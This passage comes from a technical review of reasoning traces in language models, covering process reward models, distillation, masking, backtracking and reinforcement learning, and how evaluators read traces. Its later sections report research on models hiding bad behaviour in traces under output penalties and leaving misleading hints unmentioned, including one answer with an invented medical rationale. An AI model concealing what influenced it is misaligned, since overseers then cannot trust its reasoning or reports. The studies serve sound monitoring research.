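Other researchers have tested PRMs against human judgements of long traces. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li et al., 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 grouped the paragraphs of each trace into about 16 sections, and annotators with postgraduate degrees marked every section that contained an error, including sections after the first error.

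A process reward model (PRM) flagged a section as wrong if it scored the section more than one standard deviation below the dataset's average. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had an F1 score of only 29.2 out of 100, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 26.4. Scores varied more among ordinary language models that read the whole trace and listed its errors. GPT-4-turbo did best with 40.8, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4. The PRMs were trained on mathematics, but the best one scored about the same on mathematics (29.6) as it did overall, so unfamiliar subjects don't explain the low scores.

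Part of the problem is the cutoff, because a PRM can rank the sections of one trace well and still fail if it scores some whole traces higher than others. He and colleagues therefore checked how often the lowest-scoring section of a trace contained an error. It did 49% of the time for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 32% of the time for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, whose F1 score was only 2.2. PRMs thus locate errors in long traces better than their F1 scores suggest, but still miss at least half the time on this easier test. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to how well current language models can judge traces.

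A PRM scored much worse in the expert review of Li and colleagues' program, ARBOR. Four experts reviewed steps that various methods had flagged as unsupported by the model's earlier results. Precision is the share of a method's flagged steps that the experts confirmed, and recall is the share of all confirmed steps that the method had flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
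| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 9% | 9% |
| The model's own token probabilities | 11% | 11% |

In the logic puzzle about Carol and Bob, the PRM missed a step that contradicted the model's working assumption. It instead flagged a later step in which the model correctly withdrew that assumption. One would expect this kind of mistake from a PRM that had learned to treat everything after an error as wrong, but one example can't show that this was the cause.

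The comparison favours ARBOR in several ways. ARBOR has access to the puzzle's rules and solution, while the PRM has only the text. The PRM was trained on mathematics but tested on logic puzzles, number games and plans. Li and colleagues also set its cutoff so that it flagged as much text as ARBOR did, which may have made it flag steps it had scored fairly well. Recall counts only errors that at least one method flagged, so errors that every method missed don't lower any method's score. These advantages probably widen the gap, but the PRM's precision of 9% is still too low for finding unsupported steps in puzzles of this kind.

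### PRMs that allow for repaired errors

Yang and colleagues replaced the first-error convention with two rules. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct. The original mistake still counts as wrong. In the chemistry example, 31 would count as wrong, the recalculation to 45 as correct, and the choice of option A as correct if it follows from 45.

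OpenAI's o1 applied these rules to label the training data. When people reviewed labels from three models, they accepted 96% of o1's but only 67% of GPT-4o's. The PRM trained on o1's labels picked a correct answer from 64 candidates for 81.6% of MATH500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the next-best PRM. It tied for first on AIME24.

The PRMs in these comparisons had different training data, so Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of the labels alone. They trained one PRM on all the steps and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error. With 64 candidates, the first PRM scored 79.2% on MATH500 and the second scored 78.0%. When they trained the second on extra solutions to equalise the number of labelled steps, it also reached 79.2%, though the first still led by two problems on AIME24. On MATH500, the main benefit of labelling steps after an error seems to be that each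 solution supplies more training data.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build repair into the PRM itself. For each step, their PRM estimates $b_t$, the probability that the step breaks reasoning that was valid until then, and $c_t$, the probability that it repairs reasoning that was not. The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

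$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,c_t$$

with $p_0 = 1$. Suppose that the step giving 31 has a $b_t$ of 0.8, so validity drops to 0.2. If the recalculation has a $b_t$ of 0.05 and a $c_t$ of 0.9, validity rises to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.91. Under the first-error convention $c_t$ is always 0, and validity would stay at 0.19.

PRM800K contains few labels for steps after an error, so Gan and colleagues also train on solutions labeled only for whether the result was correct. Since $p_t$ depends on every earlier step, when a flawed solution ends in a correct result, the PRM learns that something after the error must have repaired it. When they stopped this signal from reaching the earlier steps, beam search accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

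They tested best-of-N selection with six models on MATH500. The results for a small model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 are the most relevant to traces:

| How the response was chosen | Labels used to train the selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One response, no selection | None | 51.6% |
| Standard PRM | Steps, up to the first error | 46.0% |
| Conditional reward model | Steps, up to the first error | 52.1% |
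| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps, from a much larger dataset | 61.0% |
| Outcome-trained model | Results only | 62.4% |
| Gan and colleagues' PRM | Steps and results | 63.3% |

For one model, the standard PRM did worse than picking an arbitrary response, although it beat that baseline for the other five. The conditional reward model from *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), which deliberately keeps the reward low for every step after the first error, hardly helped here. This is better evidence of a mismatch with reasoning models than Zou and colleagues' fine-tuning results. But the selector trained only on outcomes, which does not model repair, came within a point of Gan and colleagues' PRM, so most of the improvement probably comes from the outcome labels.

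Gan and colleagues measured the value of repair more directly by fixing $c_t$ at 0. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points in best-of-N selection, 2.2 in reinforcement learning and 3.3 in beam search. Allowing for repair helps, but much less than one might expect from the contrast between traces and answers.

Several recent methods still rely on finding the first error. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses that error's position to decide which part of a wrong solution to penalise in reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that backtracking breaks their rule. They suggest removing the steps the model has withdrawn and scoring only the rest, so that a PRM trained on linear solutions could score traces too. They haven't tested this, and it would require reliably identifying withdrawn steps, which models often abandon without saying so.

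#### Should a repaired error still count?

Whether an error should still lower the score after the model corrects it depends on the purpose of the score. In beam search, the PRM has to predict whether a solution is worth continuing, and an error that the model has already fixed is no reason to stop. Gan and colleagues' $p_t$ suits this purpose because it describes the current state of the reasoning. A developer who wants to train a model not to make the mistake at all needs a score for the step itself, which a later correction shouldn't change.

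Two other methods score the step itself. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) keeps the sampling method but adds a language model that checks whether a continuation reached the right result only by correcting the step. If so, the success no longer counts in the step's favour. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) has GPT-4.1-mini sort the steps of successful traces into five types: useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion and error. A wrong step is an error even if the final result is correct. A reversion is a step where the model needlessly doubts or abandons correct work, which a PRM that judges only correctness could easily miss.

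*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to find the best explanation for a set of observations, and scores the trace and the final answer separately without labelling individual steps. The final answer determines the correctness score. A language model gives the trace two scores, one for the share of the observations it takes into account and one for whether it reasons from the evidence to the explanation or the other way round. The total reward is the average of the three scores. Across four models and 11 new tasks, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 points over rewarding correctness alone.

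A trace that branches, backtracks or corrects a mistake can still earn full marks on both measures. Salimi and colleagues chose them partly because a model can't easily raise its score by writing more or by hedging. Whenever a reward covers the trace, training encourages whatever scores well, including habits that don't improve the reasoning.

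## Training models on traces

When a developer distils a reasoning model, the student learns to write traces as well as answers. It reads a question $q$ followed by the response that another model wrote, and learns to predict each token $o_t$ from everything before it. For a response of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Every token has the same weight in the loss, whether it belongs to the trace or the answer. If the trace has 9,500 tokens and the answer has 500, the trace supplies 95% of the terms. Its share of what the student learns may be different, because tokens the student already predicts well add little to the loss.

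Dead ends count as much in training as the rest of the trace. A student model trained on the 24 example would learn to write 32 − 8 = 24 while the 7 was still unused, and then to notice the mistake. Developers can avoid this by leaving traces out. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one version of the language model Mellum 2 that was trained on replies alone. For the reasoning version, the loss covers the last reply together with its trace.

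### Structure and content

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged traces in different ways before training to find out which properties of a trace a student model needs. They started with 4,618 responses by QwQ-32B-Preview to mathematics problems, all with correct results, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version. They divided the traces into steps, with a new step starting at each change of direction, such as a check or a new approach. They altered steps in the trace but left the final answer unchanged.

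The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. The paper reports 56.7 for the untrained model, but that model's four scores average 54.2.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.2 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Different traces, all with wrong results | 63.1 |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
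| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| 33%, 67% or 100% of steps shuffled | 62.3, 57.2, 56.1 |
| 33%, 67% or 100% of steps deleted | 62.3, 53.5, 49.5 |
| 33%, 67% or 100% of steps swapped for steps from other problems | 63.7, 52.0, 44.5 |

Training on only the final answers, with every step deleted, made the model worse than no training at all. Training on short worked solutions from another dataset also lowered all four scores, so those solutions evidently lacked something the model needed to improve.

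The student models readily copied the surface features of damaged traces. When they were trained on shuffled steps, over 92% of their responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on swapped steps wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Their responses were long and contained many of the usual checking words, but were much less accurate.

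Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does, but the table supports a weaker claim. Damaging a third of the steps lowered scores by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as removing keywords or using traces with wrong results, so the contrast between structure and content is clear only with heavier damage. Replacing every digit ruined the model's performance, so some content has to survive. A trace with a wrong result may also consist mostly of correct steps. And shuffling changes more than the pattern of branches and checks, because a step that uses a value from an earlier step makes no sense if it now comes first. The student seems to need a text in which each step follows from what comes before it.

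### Correct results from harmful traces

DeepSeek's team had a model write clean answers from finished traces. Some developers do the reverse when a model can't solve a problem, showing it the correct result and asking for a trace that leads there. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what a student model learns from such traces.

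Qwen3-8B wrote traces for the same 935 mathematics problems under two conditions. In one, it saw only the problem. In the other, it also saw the correct answer and was told to reach it. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. Before this training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Afterwards, the copy trained on ordinary traces scored 95.1%, while the copy trained on traces written with the answer in view scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4% respectively.

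The traces written towards a known result were shorter, but length doesn't explain the difference, since a student trained on ordinary traces cut to the same length still scored 95.0%. Most of the damage came from the instruction to argue towards the result. With more neutral instructions, traces written by a model that had seen the result lowered the score by only about one point.

One symptom is that the result more often appears early, in the first fifth of the trace. This happened in 47.4% of these traces, compared with 26.6% of ordinary ones. A student trained only on the traces with an early result scored 64.2% on MATH-500, while one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Students trained on ordinary traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't account for the gap.

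The student trained on traces written with the result already known also tended to state a result early on new problems, where it wasn't given one. It wrote longer traces than the other student, despite having learned from shorter ones, and failed to produce any answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%. Lee, Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of search in its training data. A trace written to reach a known solution, such as (7 − 8/8) × 4, doesn't need to include trying 8 × 4 first, so it can't show a student what to do when the solution is unknown.

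The usual safeguard, keeping only responses with correct results, can't detect this problem because every trace passes. The experiment did not hold the wording of the final answers fixed, so wording could explain some of the effect. But the trace is the more likely cause, given the size of the loss and its dependence on where the result appears in the trace. The researchers found no such loss on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science, where the model can select an option without deriving a result.

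### Removing parts of a trace

If a student model imitates everything in a trace, removing the less useful parts should give it a better example. The results depend on which parts a developer removes and how.

In *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to convert reasoning traces into graphs and separate the steps from linking phrases such as "Let's simplify this". They then deleted different parts and fine-tuned two small models on what remained. Both were already reasoning models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the models' average accuracy on five benchmarks.

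| Deleted before training | Llama-based student (8B) | Qwen-based student (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7 | 57.0 |
| All checking steps | 62.9 | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps except checks | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| All steps | 10.4 | 18.1 |
| Only the linking phrases within checks | 31.8 | 30.4 |

Deleting the checks helped both students, and deleting the reasoning hurt them badly. But the gain from deleting checks is somewhat uncertain. More than half of the Llama-based student's gain comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems. Deleting only some of the checks gave this student averages between 53.6 and 57.1, all below the 57.7 it reached with complete traces.

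In the last row, deleting linking phrases lowered the score by more than 25 points, although the paper describes their effect as negligible. The drop was also very uneven. The Llama-based student still scored 81.3% on MATH500's competition problems, but only 32.0% on grade-school problems. A fault in formatting or grading would explain that pattern more easily than a loss of reasoning ability.

Student models may need to see checks in their training traces unless they have already learned to check. This could explain why deleting checks helped in Zhao, Yuan and colleagues' study, while Kang and colleagues found that students learned more from traces with several candidate answers than from traces that stopped at the first. Kang and colleagues trained ordinary models, whereas Zhao, Yuan and colleagues trained distilled reasoning models that had already learned to check. Those models probably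 kept checking after training on traces without checks, since their responses became only 6% to 10% shorter.

#### Reading a step without learning to write it

A developer can also keep a weak passage in the text but leave it out of the loss, which is called masking. If $I_t$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the others, the loss becomes

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_{t} I_t \log P(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

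If step 8 of the 24 example were masked, the student model would still have the repeated multiplication in its context while learning to write step 9, but it wouldn't learn to write the repetition.

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, chose what to mask by estimating each token's influence on the correct result. They used integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes a token's input from a blank to its real value and adds up how the model's prediction responds. They cut traces into segments at words such as "Wait" and calculated two measures for a segment of $N$ tokens with influences $g_1, \dots, g_N$:

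$$\text{Strength} = \frac{\sum_n |g_n|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{Consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_n g_n\right|}{\sum_n |g_n|}$$

If a segment's four tokens have influences of 3, −1, 2 and −2, the absolute values add up to 8, so its strength is 8/2 = 4. The signed values add up to 2, so its consistency is 2/8 = 0.25. The method keeps strong segments unless their consistency is above 0.8. The rationale is that a segment whose influences all have the same sign is often an unnecessary explanation or a bad mistake, whereas one with mixed signs may compare alternatives.

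About a third of the segments, containing 45% of the tokens, counted as important. The remaining segments were more repetitive, and a language model classified 49% of them as breaking off without a continuation, compared with 26% of the important ones. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter student distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged over six benchmarks with several sampled responses per problem.

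| Treatment of the training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete traces | 50.9 |
| Unimportant segments deleted | 49.2 |
| Unimportant segments masked | 51.7 |
| All but a random third of segments masked | 50.8 |
| Text after the first correct solution deleted | 47.2 |
| Text after the first correct solution masked | 51.0 |

Deleting text lowered accuracy, while masking the same text raised it slightly. This is probably because deletion leaves later steps referring to missing material, the kind of damage that hurt Li, Cao and colleagues' student models. Checks may be safer to delete because little of the later text builds on them.

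Masking improved scores by only 0.3 to 1.6 points across three students when responses were sampled, though the gains were larger when the model always chose the most probable token. Masking all but a random third of the segments did no harm, which suggests that a student can imitate far less of each trace as long as it can read the whole text. *RSI-Prime* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that run experiments. It leaves messages containing poor decisions in the record but trains only on the other messages, which make up about three-quarters of the tokens.

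### Countdown and Sudoku

Unlike the two pruning studies, *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) deleted exactly the failed branches. It used two games for which a program could write the training texts. The program used depth-first search, which follows one line of moves to its end and then returns to the most recent point where it could have chosen differently.

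For each game, the researchers trained a small "backtracking" model on complete searches, including the failed branches, and a small "direct" model on the successful path alone. The successful path resembles a final answer because it shows the working but leaves out the search. They then gave both models the same amount of computation on 200 new puzzles. The backtracking model used it for one long search, while the direct model made many separate attempts, of which only one had to be correct. This scoring suits games because a program can easily recognise a correct solution.

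The direct model did better on Countdown at every level of computation, and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku.

Search depth is part of the explanation. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each operation right 60% of the time. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, and ten independent attempts have a 91% chance of including a success. The Sudoku boards had about 60 empty cells. Even if the model filled each cell correctly 95% of the time, an attempt would succeed less than 5% of the time, and ten attempts would have only about a 38% chance of including a success. Starting again also discards much more correct work in a long puzzle than in a short one.

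The training searches were also worse for Countdown than for Sudoku. A depth-first search program solved only 57% of the Countdown puzzles, and the backtracking model came close to that ceiling. The model made more mistakes on the puzzles where the program had made more, which suggests that it had learned the program's inefficient order of search. Making it larger, up to 144 million parameters, didn't help. The direct model improved with size and found most of its solutions within ten attempts. The program solved about 98% of the Sudoku puzzles, so a larger backtracking model could still improve by imitating it.

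The Countdown comparison isn't entirely even, because the backtracking model trained on all 500,000 searches, including the 43% that never reached a solution, while the direct model trained on only the 285,000 successful paths. Some of the backtracking model's disadvantage could come from imitating the failed searches.

Mixing 32 search strategies in the Countdown searches helped. So did leaving out one step of each search that the model could work out without writing it down, which let the backtracking model match the direct one. The failed branches therefore did less harm when the text describing them was shorter.

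#### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers then trained both Countdown models further with reinforcement learning, on puzzles the models had already seen. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with 57% for the program it had imitated, and its search no longer resembled the program's. The new training rewarded the result, so the model no longer had to copy an inefficient search.

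The direct model improved differently. Qin and colleagues report that it solved 42% of the puzzles in a single attempt, but further attempts added little because its attempts had become too similar. They did not repeat this stage for Sudoku. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same advantage, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to backtrack more efficiently than imitation does.

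How much backtracking to show a model before reinforcement learning seems to depend on the task. For *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), Cai, Wang and colleagues wrote training traces with a fixed number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last correct step. They fine-tuned models on these traces, then applied reinforcement learning. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Arc-1D is a puzzle about finding the rule that transforms a pattern of cells.

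| Backtracks per training trace | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 38.6 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 59.4 | 20.8 |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 89.3 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 91.4 | 31.4 | 28.0 |

Two other small models also did best with no backtracks on Arc-1D and one on Countdown. On Sudoku the best number was five or ten, but training was erratic. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 14.4% with no backtracks, 0% with one, 28.9% with five and 0% with ten. These jumps make the exact numbers unreliable, though all three models did best on Sudoku with at least five backtracks.

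Backtracking helped on Countdown in Cai and colleagues' experiment but hurt in Qin and colleagues' first comparison. But Qin and colleagues ran that comparison before reinforcement learning and gave the direct model many attempts. Cai and colleagues scored a single response after reinforcement learning, which favours a model that can correct itself.

### How imitation and reinforcement learning change traces

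A student model that imitates another model's traces acquires that model's ways of solving problems, while reinforcement learning works with the responses a model already produces. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. They sampled 256 responses per problem from related models and grouped responses with similar wording. The table shows the average number of groups per problem for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

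| Training | AIME24, correct | AIME24, wrong | AIME25, correct | AIME25, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| Imitation | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Imitation added many distinct correct responses but left most of the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning removed wrong responses, and usually some correct ones too. This is a reason to use imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards, as is common practice.

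The number of groups can rise without any new method, because a model that is correct more often produces more correct responses to sort. The grouping also compares strings of characters, so it can separate two long traces that use the same method in very different words. The comparison between the four models is also uncontrolled, since they came from several developers and differ in their training data.

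Matsutani and colleagues also compared individual sentences. They sorted similar sentences into 2,000 kinds, ranked the kinds by how often a model used them, and found that frequency falls roughly exponentially with rank $r$:

$$f(r) \propto e^{-\lambda r}$$

Reinforcement learning made the rate $\lambda$ about 2.5 times as large, and imitation cut it to about a third. If $\lambda$ were 0.05 in the base model, the sentence type at rank 20 would be 37% as frequent as the one at rank 0. After reinforcement learning it would be about 8% as frequent, and after imitation about 72%. Reinforcement learning therefore concentrated reasoning in fewer kinds of step, while imitation spread it over more. Both made the reasoning graphs more cyclic, meaning that models more often returned to earlier kinds of step. The models trained by imitation learned from a stronger model's traces, so the wider spread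 may come from the range of steps in those traces rather than from imitation itself.

### Choices without reasons

Training can make a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct, which they call coverage when $k$ is large. Suppose each problem has two possible approaches, only one of which works, and the model picks one at random on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@4 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If the model instead uses the same approach every time it attempts a given problem, and that approach works for 60% of problems, its pass@1 and pass@4 are both 60%.

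*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss to "forks in the road", points in the training text where several ways forward look equally good and the text takes one without giving a reason. Tidy solutions contain many of these forks. For example, the answer (7 − 8/8) × 4 = 24 doesn't show why anyone would begin with 8/8.

One test of this used chains of simple equations. A starting variable leads into two chains, and only one reaches the variable in the question. Working forward from the start requires choosing a chain before anything in the solution shows which is right, while working back from the target avoids that choice. Two small models trained on backward solutions soon reached near-perfect coverage and kept it. When they were trained on forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@$k$ for large $k$ rose and then fell. The models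 had become very confident in their choice of chain, even when it was wrong.

Adding a reason at the fork prevented the loss. After 16 passes through the training data, the smaller model reached a pass@1 of 93% and a pass@32 of 100%. However, the added text includes most of the search, because it lists every variable that the target depends on before naming the right chain. The result therefore shows the value of including the search more than that of a brief justification.

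Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Coverage shrank in models that had first learned from forward solutions but held steady in those that had learned from backward ones. The training method alone therefore doesn't explain the loss. In another experiment, the researchers mixed solutions in ordinary language with solutions in code. Coverage fell sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but stayed fairly stable when each came with both.

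DeepSeek built its distilled models from a mixture of straightforward responses and long traces. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first word of a trace often determines which style follows, which can decide whether the model backtracks at all. Starting with "Okay" led to more checking and better results in mathematics. When asked for the capital of Greece, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started with "The" answered Athens immediately. When it started with "Okay", it first produced Athens, then considered Thessaloniki and ended with the wrong answer.

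The lost approaches are still in the model to some extent. Small fine-tuned models regained part of their coverage without further training when their first token was chosen at random from the eight most probable.

### Rewards for the answer alone, and for brevity

A developer who wants to avoid influencing the trace might reward only the final answer, as DeepSeek did when it scored R1's helpfulness. OpenAI had found that penalising bad behaviour in the trace can teach a model to hide it there. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that penalising it only in the output can have the same effect. First, a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise the habit to its traces. Second, because the output depends on the trace, a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, so a reward for the output that is applied to the whole response reinforces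 both.

Rewarding correct results can also leave the trace with too little influence on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that this can be remedied by giving the model a small amount of imitation training first, or by adding a reward for traces that influence the answer and are sufficient to reach it. Models trained with the added reward were as accurate as those rewarded for results alone.

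Penalties on length act on the trace more directly, because that is where most of the tokens are. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, use a milder version, a bonus for correct responses that shrinks as they get longer. For a response of $n$ tokens that includes reasoning, they multiply the bonus by

$$\lambda = e^{-n\alpha/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the average length of a reference model's responses to the problem and $\alpha$ is 0.9 times its success rate. On a problem that the reference model always solves, a response of average length keeps 41% of the bonus and one of half that length keeps 64%. On a problem that it solves one time in ten, the figures are 91% and 96%, so there is little to gain from cutting the reasoning short.

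Their comparison shows how much the choice of method matters. All the models below have 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on AIME24 is the share of problems for which at least one of three responses is correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model before further training | 46.0 | 14,195 |
| LC-R1, which cuts redundant reasoning | 36.0 | 7,972 |
| ThinkPrune, which tightens a token limit in stages | 46.0 | 6,236 |
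| When2Think | 56.0 | 10,236 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 58.0 | 8,473 |

LC-R1 lost 10 points of accuracy while ThinkPrune lost none, although ThinkPrune's responses were shorter. On AIME25, LC-R1 also kept its accuracy. DeepScaleR-Preview, which Shim and colleagues don't classify as a length-control method, beat When2Think on AIME24 with fewer tokens. Training for correct results can therefore shorten traces too, at least when they start out this long. Token counts don't show whether training removed repeated checks, abandoned branches or steps that the answer needed. To find out, a developer would have to compare the structure of the traces before and after training.

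## What evaluators can learn from the trace and from the answer

The trace contains most of the evidence about how a model worked, such as the options it rejected and the information it relied on. Models that reach the same result can have very different traces, so an evaluator who marks only the result misses these differences. But the trace can't replace the final answer, because models sometimes change their result while writing the answer. The answer is also the text that people act on, so an evaluator has to read it to judge whether it is correct and safe.

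### Influences that the answer leaves out

Evaluators can test whether a model reveals what influenced it by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the response mentions it. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that when the models used a hint, Claude's traces mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1's 39%.

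Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, checked the trace and the final answer separately for mentions of misleading hints. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once with each of six kinds of hint, which gave about 35,000 responses. In one kind of hint, a professor favoured a wrong option. In another, the prompt claimed that someone had gained unauthorised access to the answer key.

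Young counted a model as influenced if it chose the wrong option the hint pointed to, which happened in 10,506 cases. He counted a text as acknowledging the hint if it contained at least one keyword, such as "professor", "expert" or "authority" for the professor hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
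| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would find the hint mentioned in about a third of the influenced cases, compared with 88% for someone who read only the traces. The hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. The gap between these two figures follows from the overall rates, because the difference between trace-only and answer-only counts always equals the difference between total mentions in traces and in answers. It is therefore not further evidence that models hide things from the reader. If mentions in the two texts were unrelated, there would be about 6,200 trace-only cases, slightly more than Young found.

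Both definitions are loose. A model that would have picked the same wrong option without the hint still counts as influenced. Some of the keywords are ordinary words, including "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation". Traces here typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, so they may contain one of these words by chance. A model can also mention a hint just by restating the question. This may partly explain why Young's figure for traces is so much higher than Anthropic's, though the two studies also tested mostly different models. But a keyword search misses paraphrases, which lowers the figure.

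#### Differences between models

The share of trace-only cases ranged from 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash to 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, with gpt-oss-120B at 93.0% and DeepSeek-R1 at 23.7%. Much of this spread seems to depend on how much the models write in their answers. None of gpt-oss-120B's 819 influenced answers contained a keyword, but with one kind of hint, nearly all of them were a single letter with no explanation. On a question where gpt-oss-120B replied only "B", DeepSeek-R1 gave the same option and explained that it came from the hint about the answer key. Some of Step-3.5-Flash's answers may also have been incomplete, because 27% of its influenced responses reached the token limit.

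A few longer answers are more worrying. When DeepSeek-R1 responded to a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, its trace gave a reason for option B, but its answer supported the hinted option, D. The reason in the answer, which doesn't appear in the trace, was that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, leaving fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. Someone who read only the answer would see a plausible medical explanation and have no reason to suspect a hint.

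#### Differences between hints

| Hint | Influenced cases | Trace only |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 652 | 72.2% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| What the grader expects | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| A visual pattern | 186 | 40.9% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,037 | 38.7% |

Young concludes that models are open about deferring to a professor but tend to conceal less respectable influences. However, the low overall rate at which answers omitted the professor hint depends partly on which models it influenced. Four of the models that least often mentioned hints in their answers (Step-3.5-Flash, gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think) accounted for a third of all influenced cases but only about a fifth of those with the professor hint. When these four did follow the professor, they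 left the hint out of the answer at least 91% of the time.

### Whether a weaker model can follow the trace

Evaluators often use a cheaper, weaker model to read the traces of a stronger one, which works only if the weaker model can follow them. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* by giving weaker models the beginning of a trace and having them finish the problem. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models on competition mathematics (MATH), science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school admission test. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, two small models without special training in reasoning.

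Let $\mu(x)$ be the readers' average accuracy after seeing the first $x$ percent of a model's traces. The main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the average over all the cut-off points $X$:

$$\text{FOTU} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

Suppose a reader sees a quarter, a half, three quarters and then all of a trace, and solves the problem only in the last two cases. That trace scores 0.5. Traces that help the reader earlier score higher. The main ranking uses only traces with correct results.

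Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing and most concise models write the least helpful traces. The evidence about performance is mixed. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120B, came 11th out of 12 in transfer utility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39. The researchers also limited responses to 8,192 tokens, which may have lowered the measured accuracy of models that write at length.

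The evidence about conciseness is stronger. Transfer utility had a rank correlation of 0.68 with trace length, so weaker models generally got more help from longer traces. But this makes it hard to tell whether a model explains its steps well or just writes more of them. After the researchers removed the part of the score that length predicted, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the original on the LSAT, but only 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA.

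A trace can also score well by stating the answer early. When the researchers excluded beginnings of traces that already contained the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth place on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. Most other models' rankings changed much less.

#### The effect of backtracking

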